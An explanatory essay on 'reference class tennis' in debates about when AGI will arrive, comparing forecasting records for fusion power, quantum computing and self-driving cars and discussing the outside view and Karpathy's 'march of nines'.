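# Reference class tennis in AI timeline debates: fusion-style and solar-style analogies

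## What is reference class tennis?

Reference class tennis is an argument in which each side answers the other's comparison cases with a different set, and neither can show that its own set is the right one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, described it in detail in 2012 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. It tends to happen when people forecast something unprecedented, and it is especially common in debates about when AI will match human abilities. For example, one person might expect a long wait because fusion power has taken so long, while another expects a short one because solar power got cheap well before experts thought it would, and both can keep adding examples.

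Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, but definitions vary enough to change the answer to when it will arrive. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) requires a system that thinks, plans, learns and solves problems as competently as a human does, and lists six research problems that stand in the way, including continual learning and reliability. Six weeks later, the novelist Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), declared that AGI had already arrived because language models are general, whereas each earlier landmark system had a single purpose. With these two definitions, two people could agree on every fact about today's models and still disagree about whether AGI already exists.

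An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some similar milestone, will arrive. The LessWrong reference page *AI Timelines* keeps this apart from the question of takeoff speed, which is how fast things move after human-level AI exists. A single year makes a poor timeline; a probability distribution is better. One commenter on the post *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don't call it that)* (2023) gave a 10% chance by 2023, 25% by 2024, an even chance by about 2027 and 75% by 2033, and left 10% for no arrival by 2045. (The milestone there was AI that can plan and act strategically at a high level, which is not quite the usual definition of AGI.)

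A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate the odds for a new one. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that set. If 30 of 40 comparable bridges opened late, the base rate of lateness is 75%. Forecasting from these past cases is called taking the outside view. The inside view starts from the details of the case itself, such as who is engineering the new bridge and what river it crosses.

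### Where the outside view works

The outside view earned its reputation by helping people estimate how long their own projects will take, which they are bad at guessing. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this planning fallacy in the late 1970s. People focus on the steps of their plan and neglect how similar plans turned out, so they underestimate time, cost and risk.

The LessWrong page *Inside outside view* describes some of the experiments. In one, people finished a task later than they had expected, on average one day before its deadline. When the experimenters asked when they had finished similar tasks in the past, the average answer was also one day before the deadline, so they already had the information they needed to make a better forecast. In another, researchers told a group of students to picture how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping.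 These students expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a control group that wasn't told to do this expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before Christmas, so the students who pictured the details made the less accurate forecast.

Planners have turned the remedy into a procedure. Pick a class of finished projects like yours, work out the distribution of (say) their cost overruns, and see where your project probably falls in it. The first practical use came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plan for an Edinburgh tram line. The plan put the cost at £320 million, of which £64 million was for contingencies. Going by earlier projects, Arup estimated that the line had an even chance of costing no more than £357 million and an 80% chance of costing no more than £400 million. It opened in 2014, three years late, at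 £776 million, which is £628 million in 2004 prices. So the outside view moved the estimate in the right direction and still fell far short. (The reviewers had warned that their figures were probably too low for a project at so early a stage.)

Tram lines and student essays suit the method because many have been completed and nobody seriously disputes that the next one belongs with the rest. Forecasters still have some choice of class. Someone estimating how long a psychology textbook will take could use the record of all books, all textbooks, or only psychology textbooks, and would get different answers. But each of these classes contains the next, so the dispute is only about how narrow a class to use. Fusion reactors and solar panels are not nested in this way, and AGI does not obviously belong to either class.

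The economist Robin Hanson nevertheless concludes from the experiments that people who forecast the far future should also look for a class of similar cases instead of trying to picture how events will unfold. Yudkowsky objects that the method stops giving one answer when it is applied to cases unlike those in the experiments. *Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes his 2013 complaint that "everyone who uses it seems to come up with a different reference class".

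### Yudkowsky's three marks

Yudkowsky's fullest account of the problem came out of a dispute about "tool AI", software that makes suggestions and leaves people to act on them. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the research group where Yudkowsky worked. Karnofsky thought the group had neglected the possibility that a very powerful AI could work like Google Maps, which shows the driver a route that the driver is free to ignore. In a conversation with the investor Jaan Tallinn, he had gone further and argued that AI would naturally develop this way, because most software makes suggestions to people.

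Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), partly with counterexamples. Computers reallocate memory without the user's permission, cars adjust their fuel mixture without the driver's input, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the small part of software that communicates with them, so advice-giving programs come to mind first and seem more typical than they are.

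In the discussion below the post, Yudkowsky set out three marks of reference class tennis:

1. Many reference classes are possible, and everyone in the argument has a different favourite.
2. The new case differs from the members of the class more than those members differ from one another. (They may not even form a natural group; someone may have picked them afterwards because they all ended the way that person wanted.)
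3. The speaker cites the class in order to end the discussion. It always happens like this, so looking at the details would be bad reasoning.

Yudkowsky then checked Karnofsky's argument against the list. He thought other people plainly favoured other reference classes. He also thought a powerful AI was much less like Google Maps or the business-review site Yelp than those two are like each other, though he granted that one could reasonably dispute this. He found only small, forgivable traces of shutting down discussion.

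He traced the habit back to Plato. In the *Phaedo*, Socrates argues that opposites come from each other, as sleep and waking do, or the greater and the less. Since life and death are also opposites, he concludes that the living must come from the dead, and that souls must exist somewhere in between. The last step is the problem, because listing pairs like sleep and waking does not establish that death is like sleep.

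Karnofsky replied mildly that he and Yudkowsky seemed to differ over how best to play the game and how useful it could be. Another commenter objected that if Yudkowsky's list is the definition, nobody can play well, because anyone who draws soundly on past cases is by definition doing something else. The term is then just a way to call the other side's outside view bad. Another jab in the thread was that one can "win" at reference class tennis by declaring that one's own topic belongs to the class of things best discussed in detail, without regard to past cases, and then denying having played. Yudkowsky retorted that, by that logic, atheism is a religion and bald is a hair colour.

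The objection is mostly right. Whether a new case is too different from the old ones is usually what the debate is about, and accusing someone of shutting down discussion is a criticism of their manners. Neither point helps anyone estimate how long AI will take. However, an outsider can check whether several rival classes exist without taking sides, and their existence is a reason to distrust a base rate drawn from any one of them. The term is more useful in this neutral sense. *Model Combination and Adjustment* uses it in roughly this way, to describe a debate in which each participant claims that their own class is the most appropriate.

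### Ending the game with an explanation

Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, offers a way out. To Armstrong the outside view looks like ordinary induction, and in particular like regression. Collect the measurable features of many past projects and fit a formula such as

finishing time = a + b × (staff) + c × (budget) + d × (the team's own estimate),

where the data fix the values of a, b, c and d. If a team's own estimate keeps coming out below the formula's, then either the team has left something out of its model or the team is biased. Once someone has found the missing factor and put it in, the outside view has no more work to do.

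His example is Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Suppose an education minister plans to reward schools for higher test scores. If a critic knows only that such schemes have often gone wrong, the critic can list failures, the minister can list successes, and they are playing reference class tennis. But people understand why these schemes go wrong. Schools can raise scores without teaching better, and the reward gives them a reason to do so.

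Knowing the mechanism also shows where the law fails. A government that pays the manager of each shoe factory by the number of shoes produced is heading for disaster. A central bank that moves interest rates to reach a certain level of national output is fairly safe, even though shoe sales are part of that output, because one manager's figures are too small a part of the total for faking them to achieve anything. Both policies set targets for economic measures, and the mechanism explains why their risks differ.

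Armstrong counts Moore's law, the decades-long exponential improvement in computer chips, among the strong trends that lack a compelling explanation, though he thinks one very probably exists. A commenter replied that experience in manufacturing already explains it. Armstrong is much more critical of schemes that put the evolution of the human brain, the invention of farming, the industrial revolution and future machines on a single curve, because such curves rest on very few points and each event has a decent explanation of its own. He asks whether a new trove of documents about the industrial revolution would change anyone's view of how farming began. The same commenter said that a large enough trove might well do so, and complained that Armstrong kept repeating his conclusion without giving strong reasons for it. That complaint seems fair, since the claim that great transitions have nothing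 in common needs evidence too.

Armstrong still accepts one general use of the outside view, pointing out human biases, because the explanation (people are biased in a known direction) applies across cases.

His way out works only for people who have the explanation, and for AGI nobody has one that the other side accepts. Even the choice between the inside and outside views changes the forecast. In January 2023, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed forecasts of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did). Inside-view models gave earlier dates than outside-view models, and the inside-view model that Epoch AI's team found most compelling had a median of 2052. The planning fallacy would produce this pattern, but we would also see it if AI really were moving faster than past technologies.

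### A specimen: AGI and nuclear fusion

On 11 November 2021, Logan Zoellner posted "AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion" on LessWrong. The post had little influence, with a net score of zero and eight comments, but it is short enough to analyze in detail.

Zoellner argues that AGI is no closer than commercial fusion and probably much further off. He asks the reader which of two technologies, A and B, will come first. For A, which is fusion, scientists know the physical laws completely, experts agree on a blueprint that will work, and there is money to build it. None of this is true for B, which is AGI. He adds that fusion has less than an even chance of producing net energy by 2035, the target date of ITER, the large international fusion experiment.

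This is an argument from an easier case to a harder one, not really a base rate, since the class has only one member. If a technology with three advantages is still at least 15 years away, one with none of them must be further away. The argument works only if those three advantages decide which technologies arrive first, and one commenter doubted that they do. In the 1930s Hitler planned a railway with tracks three metres apart to connect the cities of Europe. It needed no dramatic new technology, but it was never built, while people have since landed on the Moon and now carry smartphones.

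Another commenter disputed Zoellner's premises, writing that there was no consensus that the tokamak (the doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber in ITER) would ever supply practically useful energy. The commenter also argued that ITER's construction cost should be compared with everything AI researchers spend on chips over a similar period, not with the cost of training one model. AI spending has since made the funding premise clearly false. Zoellner replied that something like 99% of people who have studied fusion think a tokamak built with current technology could release more energy than it consumes. That isn't enough to support his conclusion about commercial fusion, because a reactor could do this and still be useless as a power station.

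A third commenter turned the exchange into tennis by again comparing two technologies, but this time supposing that experts keep finding one harder than they expected and the other easier. The commenter argued that fusion was the harder one and AI the easier, so AI should come first. Zoellner rejected this classification, arguing that people had been predicting machines that think like humans since the time of Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers, and had been too optimistic all along. They disagreed partly because the commenter explicitly included narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, while Zoellner was talking about AGI.

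It is easy to find rivals to the classes on Yudkowsky's list in this debate. One commenter supplied them for both sides, first suggesting that AGI might resemble a nuclear bomb, which is much easier to build than a controlled reactor. The commenter then noted that fusion happens by itself in stars, while nobody has ever seen intelligence arise anywhere but on Earth.

Neither class fits AGI well. Zoellner's contains only fusion, so there is nothing else to compare it with, and nobody can tell whether fusion or AGI is the unusual case. The commenter's class is worse because its members have nothing in common except that they turned out easier than experts expected, and whether AGI will too is the question being debated. Yudkowsky warned against picking cases by outcome in this way.

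But neither of them was trying to end the discussion. Zoellner gave reasons that others could attack, and asked for quotations from anyone who thought ITER would fail. The commenter admitted not understanding either field well enough to say which would come first, and said a real answer would need more detailed knowledge. The exchange was tennis in the neutral sense, without the attempt to end the discussion that makes Yudkowsky's version a vice.

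Fourteen months later, in January 2023, Zoellner wrote the post declaring that AGI had arrived in 2022. He based this conclusion on progress in AI, without citing any change in fusion. AI had scored in the 52nd percentile on the SAT, the American college entrance test, and he proposed a rule of thumb that a large laboratory could reach average human performance on any task it was willing to spend enough on. Readers of *2022 was the year AGI arrived* objected that these systems showed only flashes of human ability. One compared them to self-driving cars, which had also looked practically solved after some impressive tests in the early 2000s. In another comment, Zoellner estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 90% of the way to AGI, and said that scaling alone would not supply the rest.

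The comparisons in these debates fall mostly into two groups. People who expect a long wait for AGI cite fusion power, quantum computing and self-driving cars, which arrived later than their promoters promised or have yet to arrive. People who expect a short wait cite solar power, genome sequencing and vaccines, which beat their forecasts. Using only the first group gives a base rate of delay of three out of three, and using only the second gives zero.

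## How late are fusion power and quantum computing?

Fusion power is the standard example of a technology that keeps being delayed. In fusion, light atomic nuclei join and release energy, as happens in the Sun. The easiest reaction to run on Earth joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, at around 100 million degrees Celsius. Tokamaks such as ITER hold the hot gas in a magnetic field. The main alternative uses lasers to crush a small pellet of fuel.

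No fusion plant has yet supplied power to a grid, so any forecast that one would have done so by now was wrong. It is harder to say how late fusion is overall, because that depends on which forecasts count and what was forecast.

### Seventy years of dates

People collected the forecasts in the table for different reasons. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* revisits the magazine's February 1968 report. *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* (2021) cites a 1997 plan for ITER in passing. Fabius Maximus' blog post *The bright light of fusion might burn away climate doomsters’ fears* (2018) quotes an interview in The Guardian. Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*, lists dates that private companies missed and predicts that all such companies will fail. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away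 is Fusion Energy?*, searched for statements that fusion was some number of years away and found 45 documents from 1985 to 2022.

| Made in | Forecast | Late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | The physicist Homi Bhabha: controlled release of fusion energy within two decades | Missed | Speech in Geneva |
| 1968 | Fusion power within 30 years | Missed | Science News |
| 1989 | US government committee: large-scale commercial use in 2015 at the earliest, probably 2030 or later | Open | Takeda and colleagues |
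| 1997 | ITER running by 2010 | Missed | *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* |
| 2005 | Demonstration power plant operating in 2025 | Missed | Takeda and colleagues |
| About 2014 | Helion: scientific breakeven by 2017 | Missed | Manheimer |
| 2014 | Lockheed: small prototype within five years | Missed | Manheimer |
| 2016 | Commercial fusion electricity "probably still 10 years away" | Missed | Takeda and colleagues |
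| By 2019 | Tri Alpha: commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020 | Missed | Manheimer |
| 2018 | Commonwealth Fusion Systems: power on the grid in 15 years | Open until 2033 | Fabius Maximus |

Eight of these ten forecasts failed, but that isn't a base rate for fusion forecasts. Manheimer chose the company promises because their dates had passed, which is the kind of selection by outcome that Yudkowsky warned about. The cautious 1989 forecast could still come true. Some early dates were also conditional. A 1976 US plan, for example, assumed budgets that the government never provided.

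The joke that fusion is 30 years away and always will be doesn't summarize any data either. Barry Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be* traces it in print to 1990, when BusinessWeek quoted the physicist Robert Park, though Takeda and colleagues found a version from 1986. The number varies with the teller, and World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fusion Power* gives it as 40 years. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, draws on 60 years around the field and remembers that a decade into the research, people promised a reactor in another decade, and that two decades in, they promised one in another two.

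Takeda and colleagues come closest to a systematic record, and they conclude that the joke is false. They fitted curves to the statements they found. Their curve for the first plant to send power to the grid put it 19.3 years away in about 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023. That means the expected dates were 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. If fusion were always 30 years away, the date would slip by ten years every decade, but it didn't slip at all between 2013 and 2023.

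The data are poor. About a dozen of the quotations are the joke, which Takeda and colleagues counted as if it were an estimate. Another comes from a book that mentions the 50-year figure to dispel it. For demonstration plants they have only one quotation from before 2000, so there is very little evidence for the figure of 19.3 years. Their straight-line fits show the wait shrinking by 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and 4.3 for a commercial one, but neither trend is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and 0.17). Their curves do better, and show pessimism growing until the early 2000s, when a commercial plant was expected to be 53 years away, and easing since then.

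Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, plot forecasts made between 1986 and 2025, taken from earlier compilations, and draw the opposite lesson. They think the plot implies that a conventional magnetic reactor won't be available in the foreseeable future. Both physicists favour rival designs, and they write that they would be surprised if no reactor unrelated to ITER were running before 2039.

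So the claim "always 30 years away" rests on anecdotes, because the two compilations track how long people expected to wait and neither compares the forecasts with what happened.

### Breakeven, net electricity and a plant that pays

Forecasters often use "breakeven" or "net energy" for goals that are decades apart:

- **Scientific breakeven** means that the fuel releases more fusion energy than the lasers or heaters deliver to it. Physicists write this as a gain, Q = fusion energy out ÷ energy delivered to the fuel, and breakeven is Q > 1.
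- **Net electricity** means that the whole machine generates more electricity than it consumes, including everything it wastes in running the lasers or magnets.
- **A competitive plant** runs most of the time, for years, and sells power at a price that people will pay.

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a Californian laser laboratory used mainly for nuclear weapons research, reached scientific breakeven on 5 December 2022, ten years after its own target date. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) puts the gain of that shot at 1.5. Later shots reached about 2.4 and then, in April 2025, 4.13. By then eight shots had passed breakeven. No tokamak has reached breakeven. The highest tokamak gain is 0.63, set by the Joint European Torus (JET) in England in 1997. In 2023 JET released 69 megajoules in a single shot, more than ever before, but at a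 gain of only 0.37.

Net electricity is much further off. John Holdren, a physicist who began working on fusion in the 1960s and later became President Obama's science adviser, calculates the shortfall in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated 2026). NIF's best shot released 8.6 megajoules, which a generator might turn into 5 megajoules of electricity, about an eightieth of what the shot consumed. JET's 2023 campaign fell short by a factor of about 70. Although NIF's gain is eleven times JET's, the two are about equally far from net electricity.

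The third goal adds problems that energy ratios don't measure. NIF manages two shots a day at best, while Holdren thinks a laser power plant would need about ten per second, over 400,000 times as many. The fuel pellets cost around $10,000 each and would have to cost a few cents. Even if a plant met these requirements, its power might cost more than power from other clean sources, since most of the cost would come from building and maintaining the reactor.

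Fusion vocabulary can make people who agree on the facts appear to disagree. Holdren writes that seventy years of research have not reached "scientific feasibility", while Wurzel and Hsu write that scientific breakeven came in 2022. They accept the same measurements, but Holdren counts all the energy that goes into the machine.

### ITER has been ten years away since 2006

ITER is a better test of the joke because the project has repeatedly set dates for roughly the same event, the start of operation. The Soviet Union proposed a joint machine in 1985, and in 2006 seven members signed the agreement to build it.

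| Year of the plan | Planned start | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2010 | 13 years |
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 years |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 years |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 years |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 years |

In the 27 years between the first plan and the last, the start date slipped by 24 years. The experiments that matter most for energy, which use tritium in the fuel, were delayed from 2035 to 2039.

ITER's delays are partly due to the difficulty of getting many governments to build one machine together, not just the difficulty of fusion. According to the World Nuclear Association, the United States pulled out after the members had approved a $6 billion design in 1998, and the rest had to redesign the machine at half the cost. The Americans came back in 2003, and the partners then argued until 2005 about where to put it. The latest plan also starts with a more complete machine than the earlier plans did,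 so part of the last slip comes from a change in what "start" means.

### The private firms

The 56 private fusion companies in an industry survey had raised $14.2 billion by July 2026. Most of their target dates for fusion power fall in the 2030s, although private companies were supposed to be faster.

The fusion company Helion has made some of the boldest promises. After missing its 2017 date for scientific breakeven, it said that its Polaris prototype would demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. In July 2025 a spokesperson told S&P Global that Polaris would generate electricity later that year (*Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant*, 2025). In February 2026 Helion announced that Polaris had reached 150 million degrees and produced measurable deuterium-tritium fusion, but no net energy. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) found that the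 company had since lowered its goal for Polaris from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion". The new goal requires only that some fusion energy end up as electricity.

Helion has also agreed to sell Microsoft power from its first commercial plant, Orion, starting in 2028. Its chief executive, David Kirtley, told Fortune (2026) in February that the first electricity was still on schedule for 2028, though meeting that date would be hard. By the summer another executive had said publicly that the plant's 50 megawatts would "in no universe" be in full operation in 2028. Neuhauser reports that full power won't come before 2029 or 2030, and that the company now promises only "initial operations" in 2028 on its website, without defining the term.

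Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, has slipped less. In 2021 it planned for SPARC, a compact tokamak, to reach net fusion energy (scientific breakeven) by 2025. In January 2026 the company expected SPARC to be nearly complete by the end of the year and to make its first plasma in 2027 (Blum, 2026, *Fusion power nearly ready for prime time as Commonwealth builds first pilot*). In August its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, called the machine "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*).

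The date for ARC, the 400-megawatt power plant that is supposed to follow SPARC, has hardly moved. Mumgaard's 2018 forecast pointed to 2033, and World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) still puts ARC on the grid in the early 2030s. SPARC is about two years late, which leaves the company less time to learn from it before ARC is due, so an outsider should probably expect ARC to slip too.

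### Quantum computing and the shrinking target

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a blend of 0 and 1. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that such a machine could factor large numbers quickly. That ability would break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption that is safe only while nobody can factor a certain kind of 617-digit number. In 2001 researchers at IBM and Stanford used Shor's method to factor 15.

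Progress since then has been slow because qubits are noisy. A good physical qubit (a device such as a superconducting circuit or a trapped ion) makes an error about once in a thousand operations, and breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of operations. Engineers therefore spread the information in one logical qubit over many physical ones. They repeatedly measure whether neighbouring qubits agree, which reveals errors without revealing the stored information, and an ordinary computer calculates the corrections.

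In the best-studied scheme, the surface code, a logical qubit of "distance" d takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits and can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors at once. A larger distance also means more qubits that can fail, so if the hardware is too noisy, adding qubits makes the logical qubit worse. Once the physical error rate falls below a threshold of roughly 1%, each increase of d by 2 divides the logical error rate by a constant factor. In December 2024 Google reported a factor of 2.14 on Willow, a chip with 105 physical qubits. Its distance-7 logical qubit made an error about once in 700 rounds of checking. At the same factor, reaching one error in a million rounds would take distance 27, or 1,457 physical qubits for each logical one.

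In 2012, the usual estimate was that breaking RSA-2048 would take a billion physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) lowered the estimate to 20 million. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered it to under a million, with a running time of under a week. Gidney assumed the same hardware quality in both papers, with one error per thousand operations and one round of error checks every microsecond. The whole reduction between them came from better arithmetic, denser storage of idle qubits and more efficient ways to prepare the special quantum states that the calculation uses up.

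Part of this comes from running a smaller machine for longer. Twenty million qubits for 8 hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a week, both upper limits, is 168 million. That is still useful, because an attacker who can't build the larger machine may be willing to wait a week.

Over roughly the same period, Google's leading chip went from 53 qubits to 105. The target was about 380,000 times the chip's qubit count in 2019 and less than 10,000 times in 2025. Theory contributed a factor of 20 to that fortyfold improvement, and adding qubits contributed a factor of 2.

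But qubit counts are a crude measure of hardware. Willow's main advance was that its qubits were accurate enough for error correction to help. IBM had already built a chip with 1,121 noisier qubits in 2023. Quantinuum's Helios, a trapped-ion machine launched in November 2025, was one of the strongest in service at the start of 2026. It has only 98 physical qubits, but they are accurate enough that Quantinuum encoded 48 logical qubits in them. Gidney's attack needs more than a thousand logical qubits with far lower error rates, and IBM plans to have a machine with 200 logical qubits in 2029.

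Quantum computing's forecasting record is also better than fusion's. Rigetti said in 2018 that it would have a 128-qubit chip within a year, and more than three years later its new system had 80 qubits. But IBM promised in 2020 to deliver a 1,121-qubit chip in 2023, and did so that December. In 2015 the cryptographer Michele Mosca gave a one-in-seven chance that someone would break RSA-2048 by 2026, and an even chance by 2031. Nothing since then has made that forecast look unreasonable. People who call quantum computing late usually mean that it isn't useful yet, not that it has missed predicted dates.

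### What the sceptics infer

The simplest lesson people draw from these cases to argue for a long AI timeline is that a proof of principle is little help in predicting when a product will arrive. Both histories support this. Shor's algorithm is over thirty years old, and the hydrogen bomb proved in 1952 that people could release fusion energy in bulk. The lesson applies less neatly to AI, because AI companies already sell products. A sceptic has to argue that today's systems are only a proof of principle for AGI. That depends on the definition of AGI and on what the systems lack, and the history of fusion can't settle either question.

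The sceptics also infer that unseen stages appear late, so a technology that looks one step from completion may be several steps away, as seems true of fusion. Rafelski and Steinmetz estimate that a one-gigawatt plant would burn about 160 kilograms of tritium a year. Laboratories licensed to store tritium typically hold 10 to 100 grams. The plant would have to breed its own supply from lithium while fast neutrons weakened its structure and made the metal radioactive. Holdren thinks these problems are not much easier than reaching breakeven.

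But the later stages were known early. Holdren chaired the committee that made the cautious 1989 forecast, and the committee's whole subject was the safety, environmental effects and economics of fusion. The optimists knew about the later stages, or could have known, but gave a date only for the first stage of the project. This is the planning fallacy again, and the remedy is to ask forecasters to date each remaining stage. Quantum computing contradicts the inference. Physicists saw early on that noise would be the main obstacle, and some thought it would be fatal, but the estimated resources needed to overcome it have since fallen a thousandfold.

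The last lesson is that investors and governments like early dates, so the people who offer them get funded and heard. Neuhauser credits Helion's bold claims with helping it raise $1.5 billion. But early dates aren't always needed to raise money, and the need for money doesn't always make people more optimistic. Commonwealth has raised $4 billion with later dates, and the researchers whose statements Takeda and colleagues collected became more pessimistic in the 1990s and 2000s, when ITER was looking for money. The incentive is still a good reason to discount what the head of an AI company says about when AGI will arrive, just as one should discount what the head of a fusion company says about when fusion will reach the grid. It is less clear how much to discount, since Helion is already nine years past its first date for breakeven, while IBM's date for its chip was right.

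## What do self-driving cars show about AI timelines?

Of the three delayed technologies, only self-driving cars run on AI. The software has to recognise what is around the car, predict what other road users will do, and decide how to steer and brake. Fusion and quantum computing are relevant to AGI only as analogies, while the history of self-driving cars is also direct evidence of how long it takes to make an AI dependable at something most adults can do.

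Engineers grade these cars by level. A Level 4 car drives without human help inside a limited area, perhaps only in good weather. A Level 5 car could go anywhere a human driver could. The boldest promises of the mid-2010s were for something like Level 5, and today's robot taxis are at Level 4 or slightly short of it.

### What the companies promised and what they run

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in 2015 that Teslas would have "complete autonomy" by 2017. In 2016 he said one would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017, and in 2017 he said people would be able to sleep safely in theirs in about two years. In 2019 he predicted a million self-driving Teslas on the road within a year, so reliable that nobody in them would need to pay attention. None of these predictions came true on time. Chris Urmson, who led the Google project that became Waymo, once hoped driverless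 cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a driving licence.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounted these promises in a sceptical blog post in 2019. He also keeps a chart of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that 18 of them have come due and none has come true, even late. His standard is strict, because he doesn't count a car as self-driving if a remote worker can help it. Someone who allowed remote help would probably mark some of the 18 as late rather than failed.

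Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, now leads the American market. It had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Collins (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, counts 15 US cities with Waymo service and lists London, Tokyo and Singapore among its planned locations. The San Francisco area has the most cars, over 1,200, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*.

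Waymo had about 1,500 cars in May 2025, so its fleet has been doubling roughly once a year. At that rate, it would reach a million cars in 2034, fourteen years after Musk's date. For now, about one in 65,000 cars on American roads is a Waymo.

California's regulator publishes the best data on how Waymo's service works. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September, up 50% on a year earlier. But Waymo gave 3% fewer rides in the third quarter than in the second. It had taken its cars off freeways in May after several safety incidents and began to put them back at the end of July. Its cars drove nearly half their miles in the third quarter without a passenger, which makes it harder to turn a profit.

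People still help the cars. Customer agents take calls from passengers, remote staff tell a confused car what to do, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers have left open. In January Brooks wrote that cars were believed to need remote help every few miles. The regulator's figures are much better than that, with 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter, or one about every 200 miles. (This may leave out questions that staff answered while the car kept moving.)

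The helpers can also become a bottleneck. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. They encountered more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters that Hubbard covers. The regulator counts any contact, however minor. People don't report every scrape, so we can't use this figure to judge whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

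Tesla is far behind Waymo. It started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and Musk aimed for 500 cars by the end of that year. A year after the launch, only about 20 cars were running without a monitor (Liu Xi, 2026, *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务*). Tesla then had 42 robotaxis registered in Texas, compared with Waymo's 577. Tesla has sped up since. In August, Bonk (2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*) thought the whole Austin fleet was probably running without monitors. In September, Tesla announced that it had passed a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Waymo drives a million miles in California about every three days.

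The company with the boldest promises has been the worst at keeping them, as with Helion in fusion. Waymo has recently made modest promises and kept them. It said it would add two cities in 2025 and did, then promised five more for 2026 and had added ten by October. Anyone who discounted every company's dates by the same amount would have been too pessimistic about Waymo and too optimistic about Tesla.

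### The march of nines

The best-known explanation for the delay comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had taken a perfect ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and thought the product was very close. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University had already driven itself on roads in 1986. Karpathy now thinks a demo is weak evidence that a product is close, because the slow part is making the system reliable, which he calls a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. His team at Tesla added two or three nines in his five years there.

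The nines matter because small errors accumulate over a long job. If each step succeeds with probability r, and the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, then

chance of finishing n steps = rⁿ.

If an AI has a 99% chance of getting each step of a task right, its chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step the chance is about 90%, and at 99.99% it is about 99%. Each additional nine lets the system complete tasks ten times as long with about the same chance of success, since 1,000 steps at 99.9% also gives about 37%. An AI that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do better.

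The march of nines, usually cited as a reason to expect a long wait for AGI, implies one only if effort per year stays roughly constant. In that case the nines come at regular intervals, about one every two years at Tesla's pace. If the total effort spent so far instead doubles every year, a project that has two nines today gets its third after 7 months, its fourth 5 months later, its fifth 4 months after that and its sixth in another 3. The same rule then predicts very fast progress for as long as the growth in effort lasts.

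The weak point is the claim that each nine takes the same amount of work. Karpathy was giving an impression, and he wasn't sure whether his team had achieved two nines or three. There is good reason to think that later nines take more work, at least in driving, because a failure that happens once in a million miles takes ten times as much driving to find as one that happens once in 100,000. If each nine takes ten times as much work as the last, doubling the total effort every year adds only one nine every 3.3 years. Simulation could reduce that work, and so could a model that generalizes well enough to handle many rare situations that weren't in its training data. Whether AI companies can quickly make their systems reliable by increasing their effort depends on how much the work grows with each nine, if it grows at all, and Karpathy's experience at one company isn't enough to establish that.

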